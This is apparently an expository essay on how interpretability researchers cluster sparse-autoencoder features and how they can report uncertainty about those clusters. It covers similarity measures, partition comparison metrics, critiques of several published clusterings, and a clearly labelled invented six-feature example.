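# Reporting uncertainty about clusters of learned features in interpretability research

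## Feature clusters and the sources of doubt about them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain what a neural network does by breaking down its internal computation. They often extract thousands of features, which are internal signals that each respond to roughly one property of the input, such as computer code or a mention of money. They then sort the features into groups and treat the groups as evidence of how the network organises what it has learned. Most researchers who do this publish a single grouping, although others may fit the same data almost as well. A reader who sees only the published grouping cannot tell which parts of it would reappear if someone repeated the work.

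### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in activation space, with one dimension per number. Each number belongs to one neuron. Neurons are hard to interpret, though they seem like the natural thing to study. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect that this happens because of superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space, that is, its own mixture of neurons.

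A feature is a direction in activation space that an interpretability method treats as one property of the input. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks really consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two halves as follows. The encoder takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a strength for every feature:

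$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from those strengths:

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to bring $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible, often with an added penalty that keeps the number of active features low. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in TopK SAEs it also keeps only the largest few values, so that most entries of $z$ are zero for any given token.

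The decoder equation is easier to interpret when one writes it feature by feature:

$$\hat{h} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, the decoder vector of feature $i$. It is the direction that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. A trained SAE's full set of features is its dictionary, and the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. For a layer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and did most of their detailed analysis on a single run with 4,096.

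### From features to clusters

A feature cluster is a group of features that a method puts together because they are similar by some stated measure. A partition divides all the items into clusters, with each item in exactly one. To partition a dictionary of features, a researcher chooses the items, measures how similar they are, runs an algorithm on the similarities and labels the groups. The researcher could have done any of these steps differently.

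The choice of items limits what a clustering can find. SAE training starts from random numbers, and Gerasimov and colleagues note that runs differing only in the seed that fixes those numbers can learn substantially different features. Dictionary size also affects which features are learned. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates this with a toy network that represents a cat as "pet" plus "cat" and a dog as "pet" plus "dog". A dictionary with room for one feature learns a blend that is active on both animals. With room for two, it learns a pet-and-cat feature, and no feature is active on both animals. With room for three, it learns "pet", "cat" and "dog" as separate features. A researcher looking for a feature that cats and dogs share would therefore find one in the smallest and largest dictionaries but not in the middle one.

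The text sample also limits which features can be told apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two properties always occur together in the training activations, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. A sample in which every page of mathematics also contained code could yield one feature where a broader sample would yield two. Researchers also discard some features before clustering. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) dropped every feature with an activation density above 0.01 (roughly, those active on more than 1% of tokens), because such features fire in unrelated contexts and are hard to interpret. This filter is sensible for the paper's purpose, but it can also remove broad features that would have joined two groups.

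The next choice is the similarity measure, and three families are in use. The cheapest compares decoder vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means two decoder vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The calculation uses only the SAE's weights and no text, which explains much of its appeal and also its main weakness. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) lists what the cosine leaves untested, including whether two features are active on the same tokens and whether one changes the other. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces a further problem to the split between encoder and decoder. The encoder alone determines when a feature is active, so an SAE can learn a decoder vector that points in the right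 direction for a feature that almost never fires, because other features keep taking the few active slots. Two features with nearly parallel decoder vectors may therefore have very different firing patterns.

Clustering by joint activation uses the firing records directly. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and recorded the activity of an SAE with about 16,000 features. They counted a feature as firing when its strength exceeded 1, cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted two features as co-occurring when both fired in the same block. Another threshold or block length would also have been reasonable. They then tried five formulas for turning the counts into a similarity score. These formulas can give very different scores for the same pair. Suppose that a rare feature fires in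 10 blocks, and that a common feature fires in those same 10 and in 990 others. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared blocks by the rarer feature's total, which gives 10/10 = 1. The Jaccard similarity divides it by the number of blocks in which either feature fires, which gives 10/1,000 = 0.01.

In Li and colleagues' data, the choice of co-occurrence measure affected the groups less than one might expect from this arithmetic. The groups differed between measures, but all five measures produced one group of features for code and mathematics.

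Researchers can also group features by their effect on the model's output. They change a feature's strength, record how the next-token predictions shift, and group features that cause similar shifts. This is closest to what most readers mean by "function", but it is harder to determine because the same intervention can have different effects in different contexts. The result therefore depends on which prompts are used in the test. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) sets out to measure this variation across contexts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach with neurons instead of SAE features, linking neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions.

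An algorithm then uses the similarities to produce the partition, and the number and shape of the clusters depend heavily on its settings. The neuron study just mentioned used the Leiden algorithm, which searches a network of linked items for densely connected communities, and ran it at several resolutions because a finer resolution breaks communities into smaller ones. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used an algorithm related to k-means that fits a low-dimensional subspace to each group, and ran it once with 512 clusters and once with 768. Such methods start from an initial guess and improve it step by step, so different starting points can produce different partitions. That study picked its starting directions by a greedy rule and reports much better convergence than with random ones.

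Some clustering algorithms need no preset number of clusters but can put very different vectors in the same cluster. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) links decoder vectors of the language model Mistral-7B whenever their cosine is at least 0.5 and treats every connected chain as a cluster. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so two links in a row can join vectors that are 120 degrees apart and point in largely opposite directions. For the older model GPT-2, the paper uses spectral clustering, which splits items according to the overall pattern of their similarities. The median ratio of cluster size to cluster dimension is reported as 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. This ratio measures how redundant the vectors in a cluster are, and both values support the paper's claim that these vectors overlap. The difference between the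 values is much weaker evidence that the models differ, since some of it may come from the change of algorithm.

Even with every setting fixed, near-ties remain. The number of possible partitions grows extremely fast. Khinvasara and Pikovski (2026), in *Methods for Counting and Enumerating Set Partitions*, list the exact counts, which mathematicians call Bell numbers:

| Items | Possible partitions |
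|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 203 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 20 | about 5.2 × 10¹³ |

The number of ways to partition a dictionary of 16,384 features is, by one approximation, about 48,000 digits long. No algorithm searches more than a tiny fraction of these partitions. Many of them differ only in where they put a few features, and will score almost the same by any sensible criterion. Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, observe that for this reason a statistical model of the data typically spreads its probability over many similar partitions. An algorithm that returns only one partition does not show how close the next-best ones were.

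In the last step, a person or, increasingly, a language model reads the texts that most strongly activate a group's features and writes a short label. A fluent label is weak evidence that the group is real. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing, and still obtained plausible automatic explanations of the features. Labels can also obscure changes in membership, since "mathematics" would describe a group equally well with or without one borderline feature.

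### An invented example with six features

A small example makes these doubts easier to keep apart. It is invented, and no real model stands behind its numbers. Take six features from one dictionary. Features A, B and C respond to code, E and F respond to mathematics, and D responds to both (it might be active on numerical programs, say). Suppose that a researcher has 100 sampled partitions of these six features, and that only three different partitions occur among them:

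| Partition | Clusters | Count out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | {A, B, C} {D, E, F} | 40 |
| P2 | {A, B, C, D} {E, F} | 35 |
| P3 | {A, B, C} {D} {E, F} | 25 |

P1 is the most frequent partition, so a researcher who could report only one might well choose it. Readers would then conclude that D is a mathematics feature, although it falls outside the mathematics cluster in 60 of the 100 partitions.

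The co-clustering matrix keeps the information that this choice discards. For each pair of features, it gives the share of the 100 partitions in which both are in the same cluster. D and A share a cluster only in P2, so their entry is 35/100 = 0.35. D and E share a cluster only in P1, so their entry is 0.40.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
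| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An entry's meaning depends on where the partitions came from. If they came from repeated runs with something changed each time, the entry is a co-clustering frequency, which describes how stable the procedure is. If they came from a posterior (a probability for every possible partition, given the data, a model of the data and a prior), the entry estimates a co-clustering probability, which can support different claims from a frequency of the same value.

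Only D's cluster membership is uncertain. The code features A, B and C are grouped together in every sample, and so are E and F.

The number of clusters can also be uncertain. In the example, 75 partitions have two clusters and 25 have three. Published work often doesn't show this uncertainty because the researcher fixes the number beforehand. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), for instance, instructs a language model to produce an exact number of clusters and leave no feature out. Fixing the number at two for the six features would leave 31 of the 203 possible partitions and exclude P3, in which D belongs with neither group. There may be no single right number. When Li and colleagues asked for two groups, they got one for code and mathematics and one for English text. When they asked for three, the English group split into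 one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. Both descriptions can be accurate at their own resolution. At the coarser one, all six invented features would probably be in a single cluster.

The 100 partitions cannot be used to settle the harder question of whether clusters exist at all. K-means will return two clusters when set to find two, even in a cloud of evenly spread points. If the cloud happens to be slightly longer in one direction, it may return nearly the same two every time. The entries of 1.00 among A, B and C therefore show that the procedure groups these features consistently, but they are not evidence of a gap between code features and everything else. To test for a gap, the researcher needs a null model, meaning data or a network built to lack the structure in question and analysed in the same way.

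### Measuring how far two partitions differ

One can compare two partitions of six features by eye, but comparing partitions of thousands requires a numerical measure. Two such measures are standard, and both require that the partitions cover the same items.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of items. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, give the formula in a form equivalent to this one:

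$$\text{ARI} = \frac{s - ab/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - ab/T}$$

Here $a$ is the number of pairs that share a cluster in one partition, $b$ is the number in the other, $s$ is the number that share a cluster in both, and $T$ is the total number of pairs. The term $ab/T$ is the expected value of $s$ under random shuffling of the items with cluster sizes fixed. An ARI of 1 means the partitions are identical, 0 means they agree no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

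The six features form $T$ = 15 pairs. P1 has two clusters of three, with three pairs each, so $a$ = 6. P2 has a cluster of four, with six pairs, and a cluster of two, with one pair, so $b$ = 7. Four pairs share a cluster in both P1 and P2 (AB, AC, BC and EF), so $s$ = 4. Chance would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 such pairs. The ARI between P1 and P2 is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

The ARI may look low for two partitions that disagree about one feature because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. The unadjusted Rand index, the share of pairs on which the partitions agree, is 10/15 = 0.67, but random partitions with the same cluster sizes would agree on 0.51 of the pairs on average.

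Gates and Ahn's main point is that the correction depends on what "random" means. The usual ARI holds the cluster sizes fixed. For P1 against P2, their formulas give 0.33 if only the number of clusters is fixed, and 0.13 if every possible partition of the six features is allowed. Researchers who report an ARI rarely justify their baseline. The usual baseline does not match k-means, which fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes.

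Variation of information (VI) is a distance, so 0 means identical partitions and larger values mean more disagreement. It builds on entropy, the uncertainty in bits about which cluster a randomly chosen item belongs to:

$$H(P) = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\log_2\frac{n_k}{N}$$

where $n_k$ is the size of cluster $k$ and $N$ is the number of items. Wade and Ghahramani give the VI in a form that one can rewrite as

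$$\text{VI}(P, Q) = 2H(P, Q) - H(P) - H(Q)$$

where $H(P, Q)$ is the entropy of the finer partition that results from applying both divisions at once. P1 has two equal clusters, so its entropy is 1 bit. P2 has clusters of four and two, with entropy 0.918. Applying both divisions leaves {A, B, C}, {D} and {E, F}, with entropy 1.459. The VI is 2 × 1.459 − 1 − 0.918 = 1.00 bit. The largest possible value for six items is $\log_2 6$, about 2.58 bits.

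The ARI and VI both average over all the items, so in a dictionary of realistic size they barely change when a single feature moves. If one feature moves between two clusters of 300, the ARI is 0.99 and the VI is 0.03 bits, which almost anyone would report as near-perfect agreement. The move is visible in that feature's row of the co-clustering matrix, which matters if a paper's argument depends on the feature.

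Low ARI values also need careful interpretation, because a value of about 0.3 can come from one misplaced item in a tiny set or from widespread disagreement in a large one. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that clustered prompts by their SAE activations and compared the clusters with the languages of the prompts. A method that linked each prompt to its nearest neighbours and then ran the Leiden algorithm reached an ARI of 0.315, while two standard algorithms reached 0.130 and 0.118 on the same data. The items were prompts, so the result does not carry over directly to clusters of features, but it shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. The best score is almost the same as the ARI of 0.32 between P1 and P2, which disagree about only one feature out of six.

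## Published feature clusterings and the checks behind them

Researchers who publish a clustering usually test it. The tests vary as much as the clusterings do, and few help determine whether a slightly different grouping would have worked as well.

Five studies differ in what they group and on what basis. Li and colleagues grouped SAE features that fire in the same stretches of text. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in the summer 2024 cohort of the PIBBSS research programme, grouped features that fire on the same token. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* builds new groups for each prompt from features whose activity rises and falls together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped neurons by their role in producing particular answers. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens by how a model's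 components respond to them.

| Study | Items | Similarity | Algorithm | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 16,000 SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-2b | Firing in the same 256-token blocks | Spectral clustering | Chosen by the researchers; 2 and 3 in the maps they label |
| Clarke and colleagues | SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b | Firing on the same token (Jaccard) | Delete weak links, keep connected groups | Follows from a limit of 200 features on the largest group |
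| *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* | The most active SAE features for a prompt, across the layers of Gemma-2-2b | Correlation above 0.9 between features in neighbouring layers | Keep connected groups | Follows from the cut-offs; typically 2 or 3 groups have a large effect |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons that contribute to an answer by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Which input tokens drive a neuron and which outputs it promotes | Spectral clustering | Chosen by hand; 16 and 64 in the comparison of methods |
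| Gordon and colleagues | 780,000 tokens in context, from Pythia-14M | Distance between susceptibility vectors | Repeated search for well-separated groups | 510 |

### Features outside every cluster

Clarke and colleagues started with a network linking features that fired on the same token. Many features had a great number of links, so the researchers deleted weak ones until the largest connected group had at most 200 features. Most features then had no links and belonged to no cluster.

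A limit of this kind sets one threshold for the whole dictionary, so a disturbance in one part can change the clusters everywhere else. This happened with Gemma-2-2b, where many features fire together on the marker that opens every text. Those strong links pushed the threshold very high, so the researchers had to leave such markers out of the counts.

HDBSCAN, an algorithm that clusters points in dense regions and labels the rest as noise, can leave out even more features. In informal experiments on SAE decoder vectors, using cosine similarity, it labelled more than 90% of the features as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2b. In GPT-2 Small, the best layer had only about 35% of its features in clusters, and the share depended on the settings. Some clusters were still easy to interpret, such as a cluster of 17 features for compass directions.

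Both methods produce a subpartition, a partition of some of the items that leaves the rest unassigned. Its advantage over a full partition is that readers can see which features the algorithm did not place. K-means would put every feature in a cluster, and the badly placed ones would look like the others.

Leaving a feature out of a cluster can also be a mistake, or at least debatable. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in GPT-2 Small for the months of the year that lacks May, although the dictionary has a feature that appears to respond to May. In the first layer of Gemma-2-2b, they found a cluster for the number words from "two" to "ten" that lacks "one". For the second case, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find a direction in activation space associated with number words. The feature for "one" was closer to that direction than any feature in the cluster, but it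 rarely fired together with the cluster's features.

Clustering by direction would therefore probably include "one", although clustering by joint firing excludes it. The researchers conclude that their algorithm represented the firing data correctly. They suspect feature absorption, in which a feature does not fire where expected because another feature has taken over part of its role. Repeating the analysis with the same similarity measure could exclude "one" every time, and a reader who saw only those results would think its position was settled.

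Membership can also change what a feature seems to mean. One GPT-2 Small feature fires mostly on "Tuesday", and anyone who looked at it alone, or whose clustering missed it, would label it that way. But its cluster contains features for all the days of the week, and it also fires alongside the feature for any given day when that day's token has no space in front. The researchers found these examples by hand, however. For Gemma-2-2b, they looked for interpretable clusters among those with five to seven features, and they say that clusters in this model tend to be less interpretable in general.

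### Tests against chance

Two independent features $i$ and $j$ that fire on shares $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ of tokens would fire together by chance on a share $p(i)\,p(j)$. Clarke and colleagues compared this expectation with the actual counts in dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features. Many pairs fired together less often than expected and some fired together more often, though the excess shrank as dictionaries grew. This is good evidence that features depend on one another, but it doesn't show where cluster boundaries lie, because a pair's excess can be real whether or not the two features end up in the same cluster.

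Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire together also have similar decoder vectors. They clustered the features once by joint firing and once by cosine similarity, then compared the two clusterings using adjusted mutual information, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's joint-firing group from its decoder vector, and scored it on a held-out 20% of features. To compare with chance, they shuffled the cosine-based labels in the first test and used random decoder vectors in the second. The real results were 954 standard deviations from the random ones in the first test and 74 in the second.

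So firing patterns and directions are clearly related. But the large numbers do not show that the two clusterings agree closely, because significance grows with the number of features. Suppose two clusterings each split 16,000 features into equal halves and agree on 55% of them, where chance would give 50%. Their agreement would be almost 13 standard deviations above chance, but they would disagree about 7,200 features.

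The significance figures also refer to the phi coefficient, which matched the geometry best out of five co-occurrence measures. The results are so far from chance that picking the best of five hardly affects their significance, but the published match is closer than the other four measures would give.

The same paper has a measure of clustering that needs no partition. The researchers estimated the entropy $H$ of the cloud of decoder vectors from the distances between near neighbours, and subtracted it from the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance:

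$$\text{clustering entropy} = H_{gauss} - H$$

They plot this for each layer with a 95% confidence interval. By its definition, a larger value means a stronger departure from the Gaussian, yet they cite the lower values in the middle layers as evidence of strong clustering there, which seems backwards. Clumps are also only one possible cause of a high value, since any non-Gaussian shape would raise it. Whichever reading is right, the intervals describe the cloud as a whole and don't show which features belong together.

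### Token clusters from sampled weights

Gordon and colleagues, of the research organisation Timaeus, ran the most elaborate checks. They studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and took 60,000 tokens with their preceding text from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a text collection. They therefore clustered inputs rather than features. But they interpret the clusters as signs of structure inside the model and compare them with SAE features, so the same doubts arise.

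They describe each token by its susceptibilities, one for each of 32 components of the model, such as an attention head:

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the token, $x$ is the text before it and $w$ is the model's weights. The loss $\ell_{xy}(w)$ measures how badly the model predicts this token, and $L(w)$ is the average loss over all tokens. The term $\phi_C(w)$ is the change in average loss when only the weights of component $C$ move away from their trained values. The covariance is computed over many slightly altered versions of the weights. Two tokens have similar susceptibilities if changes to the components affect the model's predictions of them in similar ways.

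The altered weights come from a Bayesian posterior that the researchers confined to the neighbourhood of the trained model. They drew 100 samples from each of four chains, 400 in total. Each susceptibility is a covariance across draws, so it cannot be computed from a single draw. Together, the 400 draws yield 32 susceptibilities per token, which the algorithm uses to produce one set of clusters. The sampling therefore gives no measure of uncertainty about the clusters. Clustering each chain's susceptibilities separately and comparing the four results would show how much sampling noise affects the clusters, but it would not give a probability for each partition.

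The algorithm links each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searches for groups with low conductance:

$$\text{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar{S})}{\min(\text{vol}(S),\ \text{vol}(\bar{S}))}$$

The numerator is the total weight of the links that leave group $S$, and $\text{vol}(S)$ is the total weight of the links attached to its members. A conductance near 0 means almost all the links stay inside the group. The search starts from a random token and ranks others by how often a random walk from that token would visit them. It then cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest, sets that group aside and starts again from another random token. It rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. It also rejects groups that contain more than 99% of the ranked tokens, treating these as part of a large undivided mass.

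This procedure found 510 clusters, many of which make sense. For instance, one contains asterisks used for multiplication, and another contains asterisks used for italics. The mean cluster size is 976 tokens, so the clusters contain about 498,000 of the 780,000 tokens and leave out some 36%. The researchers tuned the random walk to reach roughly 10,000 tokens, so no cluster can be much larger than that.

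Gordon and colleagues write that their results are robust to reasonable variations in these settings, but add that different settings could change the boundaries of the 510 clusters. Their appendix on the algorithm lists a single value for each of six settings, so a reader cannot tell which clusters would remain with, say, 30 neighbours or a different sequence of random starting tokens.

The published list of clusters suggests that other groupings would fit about as well. Four clusters have labels that amount to "the word *and* in a list or in technical text", and all four match the same SAE feature. Two more consist of the word "States" after "United". Merging the four *and* clusters would produce one cluster with an equally clear theme and reduce the total from 510 to 507, so 510 is not a count of the patterns that the model has learned.

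The researchers tested the clusters in several ways, first by reading examples. A language model wrote the labels and people reviewed them. The main text describes a further check of 30 randomly selected clusters, but the appendix describes 30 examples from each of 12 clusters, only some of them chosen at random. In seven of the 12, more than 90% of the examples fitted the theme, and only one cluster fell below 75%. These are good purity results for the 12 clusters, but a purity check cannot detect when a cluster has been split too finely, since each of the four *and* clusters would pass it.

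The researchers found matching SAE features for 259 clusters, or 50.8%. No SAE was available for Pythia-14M, so they used three from the larger Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. They took up to 30 examples from each cluster and examined a window of about 60 tokens around each target token. A feature counted as unusually active if its activation at the target was at least 0.1 and was in the top tenth of its values in the window. It matched the cluster if this happened in at least 80% of the examples. Almost all the matching features were unusually active on less than 5% of the examples from other, randomly chosen clusters.

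That last figure shows that most matches are fairly specific, but some look odd. Feature 1074 of layer 3 is the listed match for the variable name *v* after "Let", for the LaTeX command "usepackage" and for a path separator in email addresses, which have no obvious pattern in common. Many clusters also consist of a single repeated token, and a feature for that token would match wherever one drew the cluster's boundary. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate, because several SAE features can be active on a token while their method allows each token only one cluster.

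A third check replaced the posterior with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The algorithm then found 288 clusters with a mean size of 567, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate groups. This supports the claim that the posterior contributes something. The check is a weak test of whether the clusters exist, because the noisy weights still came from a trained model. The researchers also say they have no clear metric for cluster quality, so the larger number of clusters does not by itself prove that the method is better.

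The last check was to run the same procedure on other models. It found 358 clusters in the 31-million-parameter version of Pythia, then 254, 311, 241 and 249 as the models grew to 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the patterns had already appeared in the smallest model. The decline is hard to interpret because the measurement also changed. The number of components rose from 32 to 410, and the researchers changed a sampling setting for the two largest models. They mention harder sampling and noisier distances as possible causes of the decline.

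They therefore also kept the 510 clusters fixed and measured their conductance in networks built from the larger models' susceptibilities. The conductance was well below 1 in every model, whereas random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1. This is the strongest of the checks, since it shows that tokens that are close together in one model tend to be close in others. It still does not favour the published boundaries over nearby alternatives. If two small clusters have link weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ leaving them, volumes $v_1$ and $v_2$, and a total weight $w_{12}$ between them, their union has conductance

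$$\frac{w_1 + w_2 - 2w_{12}}{v_1 + v_2}$$

Merging two clusters never gives a conductance higher than the larger of their separate values, so a coarser partition would also pass the test. A finer one often would too, because a random half of a cluster with conductance 0.3 has an expected conductance of about 0.65, which is still far below the value for random tokens. A stricter test would compare each cluster with random sets that contain the same words, because repeated words alone could explain the low conductance of some clusters.

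### Supernodes in diagrams of a model's computation

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one particular output, with features or neurons as nodes and their influence on each other as links. Such graphs can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge them into supernodes, which are groups of features drawn as one node. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier researchers did this largely by hand. In a well-known example, a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and people grouped the nodes into steps such as "Texas" and "say Austin". Hand grouping draws on a lot of knowledge about the features, but researchers usually don't record the alternatives they nearly chose.

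Language models can also group the features, as in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. This makes the grouping easy to repeat, so a researcher could ask for 100 groupings and summarize them in a co-clustering matrix. However, even if the language model groups the features consistently, its groups need not match how the studied model uses them.

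Arora and colleagues automated the grouping with an explicit measure of similarity. For each prompt, they compute how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. They calculate the cosine similarity between two neurons separately for inputs and outputs, set negative values to zero and take the harmonic mean. Two neurons score high only if they are similar in both respects. For example, similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs have a harmonic mean of 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. They then average the scores over prompts, choose the number of clusters by hand and run spectral clustering.

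They report three quality measures for nine variants of the method. These are the results for three of the variants, with 16 clusters and then with 64:

| Variant | Silhouette score (higher is better) | Unevenness of cluster sizes (lower is better) | Pairs in a cluster with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (the method adopted) | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
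| Ordinary mean with negatives set to zero, unnormalised | 0.09 / 0.27 | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| K-means | −0.06 / 0.02 | 2.97 / 4.16 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

K-means does badly on all three measures, so the comparison rules out some groupings. The choice between the first two variants depends on how much one cares about evenly sized clusters. The silhouette score compares an item's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. An average of 0.07 means that a typical neuron is barely closer to its own supernode than to the next one. Many neurons could probably switch supernodes without much effect on the score, which a diagram with 16 neat boxes doesn't show.

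The researchers also scored the labels. They had a language model predict each supernode's behaviour from its label, then correlated the predictions with the real values. For inputs, labels written by people and by a language model did about equally well, with mean scores of 0.779 and 0.774 respectively. But the real values are averages over the whole supernode, so moving one neuron in or out of a large supernode would hardly change the score.

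### What an intervention on a cluster proves

Many researchers regard interventions as the decisive test. They ablate a cluster by setting its features to zero, or amplify it by raising their activations, and check whether the output changes as the cluster's label would suggest. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* reports a striking example. When asked for the capital of China, the model initially gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After the researchers ablated a group of features associated with China, the most likely answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. The ablation evidently changed which country's capital the model gave, but not the kind of answer.

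The researchers then ablated one group while amplifying another. For a question about China's language, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group made "English" the top answer, with a probability of 71%. They counted how often such a swap produced the intended answer when they changed the concept (China to Nigeria), the relation (capital to language) or both:

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
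|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs, such as past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The test questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the groups, which makes the high figures more convincing. The paper also reports that the groups capture concepts more fully than single features do, and that ablating a group often leaves performance on other tasks intact. For the first two tasks, there is little doubt that the groups have the effects the researchers attribute to them.

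The researchers chose these groups by rules that differed between tasks and depended partly on what worked, which suggests that there may be no single right grouping. For countries, they ablated candidate groups and kept the ones whose removal changed the answers most systematically. For translation, no single group worked well enough, so they combined several. In both tasks, they then kept only the features that recurred across prompts. For verbs, they used a separate group for each prompt because this gave the best steering.

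The main China group was identical whether the prompts asked about capitals or currencies, and the language groups from prompts about China and Nigeria differed only in a few links. The same features grouped together again after part of the prompt changed, which a successful ablation cannot show, so this less prominent result is better evidence about membership.

The six invented features make the difference concrete. Suppose that a researcher ablates groups of them and measures the drop in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 percentage points either way:

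| Features ablated | A cluster in | Test prompts | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, E, F | P1 | Mathematics | 42 ± 3 |
| E, F | P2 and P3 | Mathematics | 40 ± 3 |
| A, B, C, D | P2 | Code | 52 ± 3 |
| A, B, C | P1 and P3 | Code | 50 ± 3 |

A researcher who had published P1 would ablate D, E and F, see accuracy fall by 42 points and report that the intervention confirmed the mathematics cluster. A researcher who had published P3 would ablate only E and F, see accuracy fall by 40 points and report the same. Both would be right about the effect. More prompts would narrow the intervals around 42 and 40 until they no longer overlapped, and the researchers could then conclude that D contributes a little to mathematics. But D contributes just as much to code, so they would still not know which cluster to put it in.

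A confidence interval for an intervention effect is calculated for a fixed group, here {D, E, F}, and describes how far the estimate might be off because the researcher tested a limited sample of prompts. It doesn't measure confidence in the partition. The group occurs in 40 of the 100 sampled partitions, and that number stays the same whether the ablation test uses 100 prompts or 100,000. A formal statistical guarantee for an effect has the same limit, as long as it applies to a group that someone chose beforehand. If the researcher picked the group because it did well on the same prompts used to estimate the effect, even the interval for the effect will be too optimistic.

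Interventions can help locate cluster boundaries when features interact. In the table, D adds about 2 points to whichever group it joins, and additive effects like this are compatible with any grouping of the features. If the model instead needed only one of E and F to answer mathematics questions, ablating either alone would do little damage, but ablating both would do a lot. That pattern would be a reason to treat E and F as a unit, and a researcher can find it only by ablating them separately as well as together.

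The most useful comparison is therefore with alternative groups, which the sampled partitions already provide. For D, this means testing {D, E, F} against {E, F} on mathematics and {A, B, C, D} against {A, B, C} on code, as in the table. In a real dictionary, the alternatives would come from other runs, settings or similarity measures. If the published group does no better than the alternatives, the researcher can still claim the effect for the features that appear in every group.

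Comparing a cluster with matched random groups addresses a more basic objection, that ablating any few features might do similar damage. The groups should have the same number of features as the cluster, come from the same layers and have similar firing rates and strengths, because larger and more active groups tend to disrupt a model more. Beating 1,000 such groups is a meaningful test but often an easy one, because three features drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,000 will almost never include both E and F. Among the six invented features, however, 4 of the 20 possible groups of three contain both, and if A, B and C have no effect on mathematics, all four would lower accuracy by 40 to 42 points.

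## Evidence from retraining the feature dictionary

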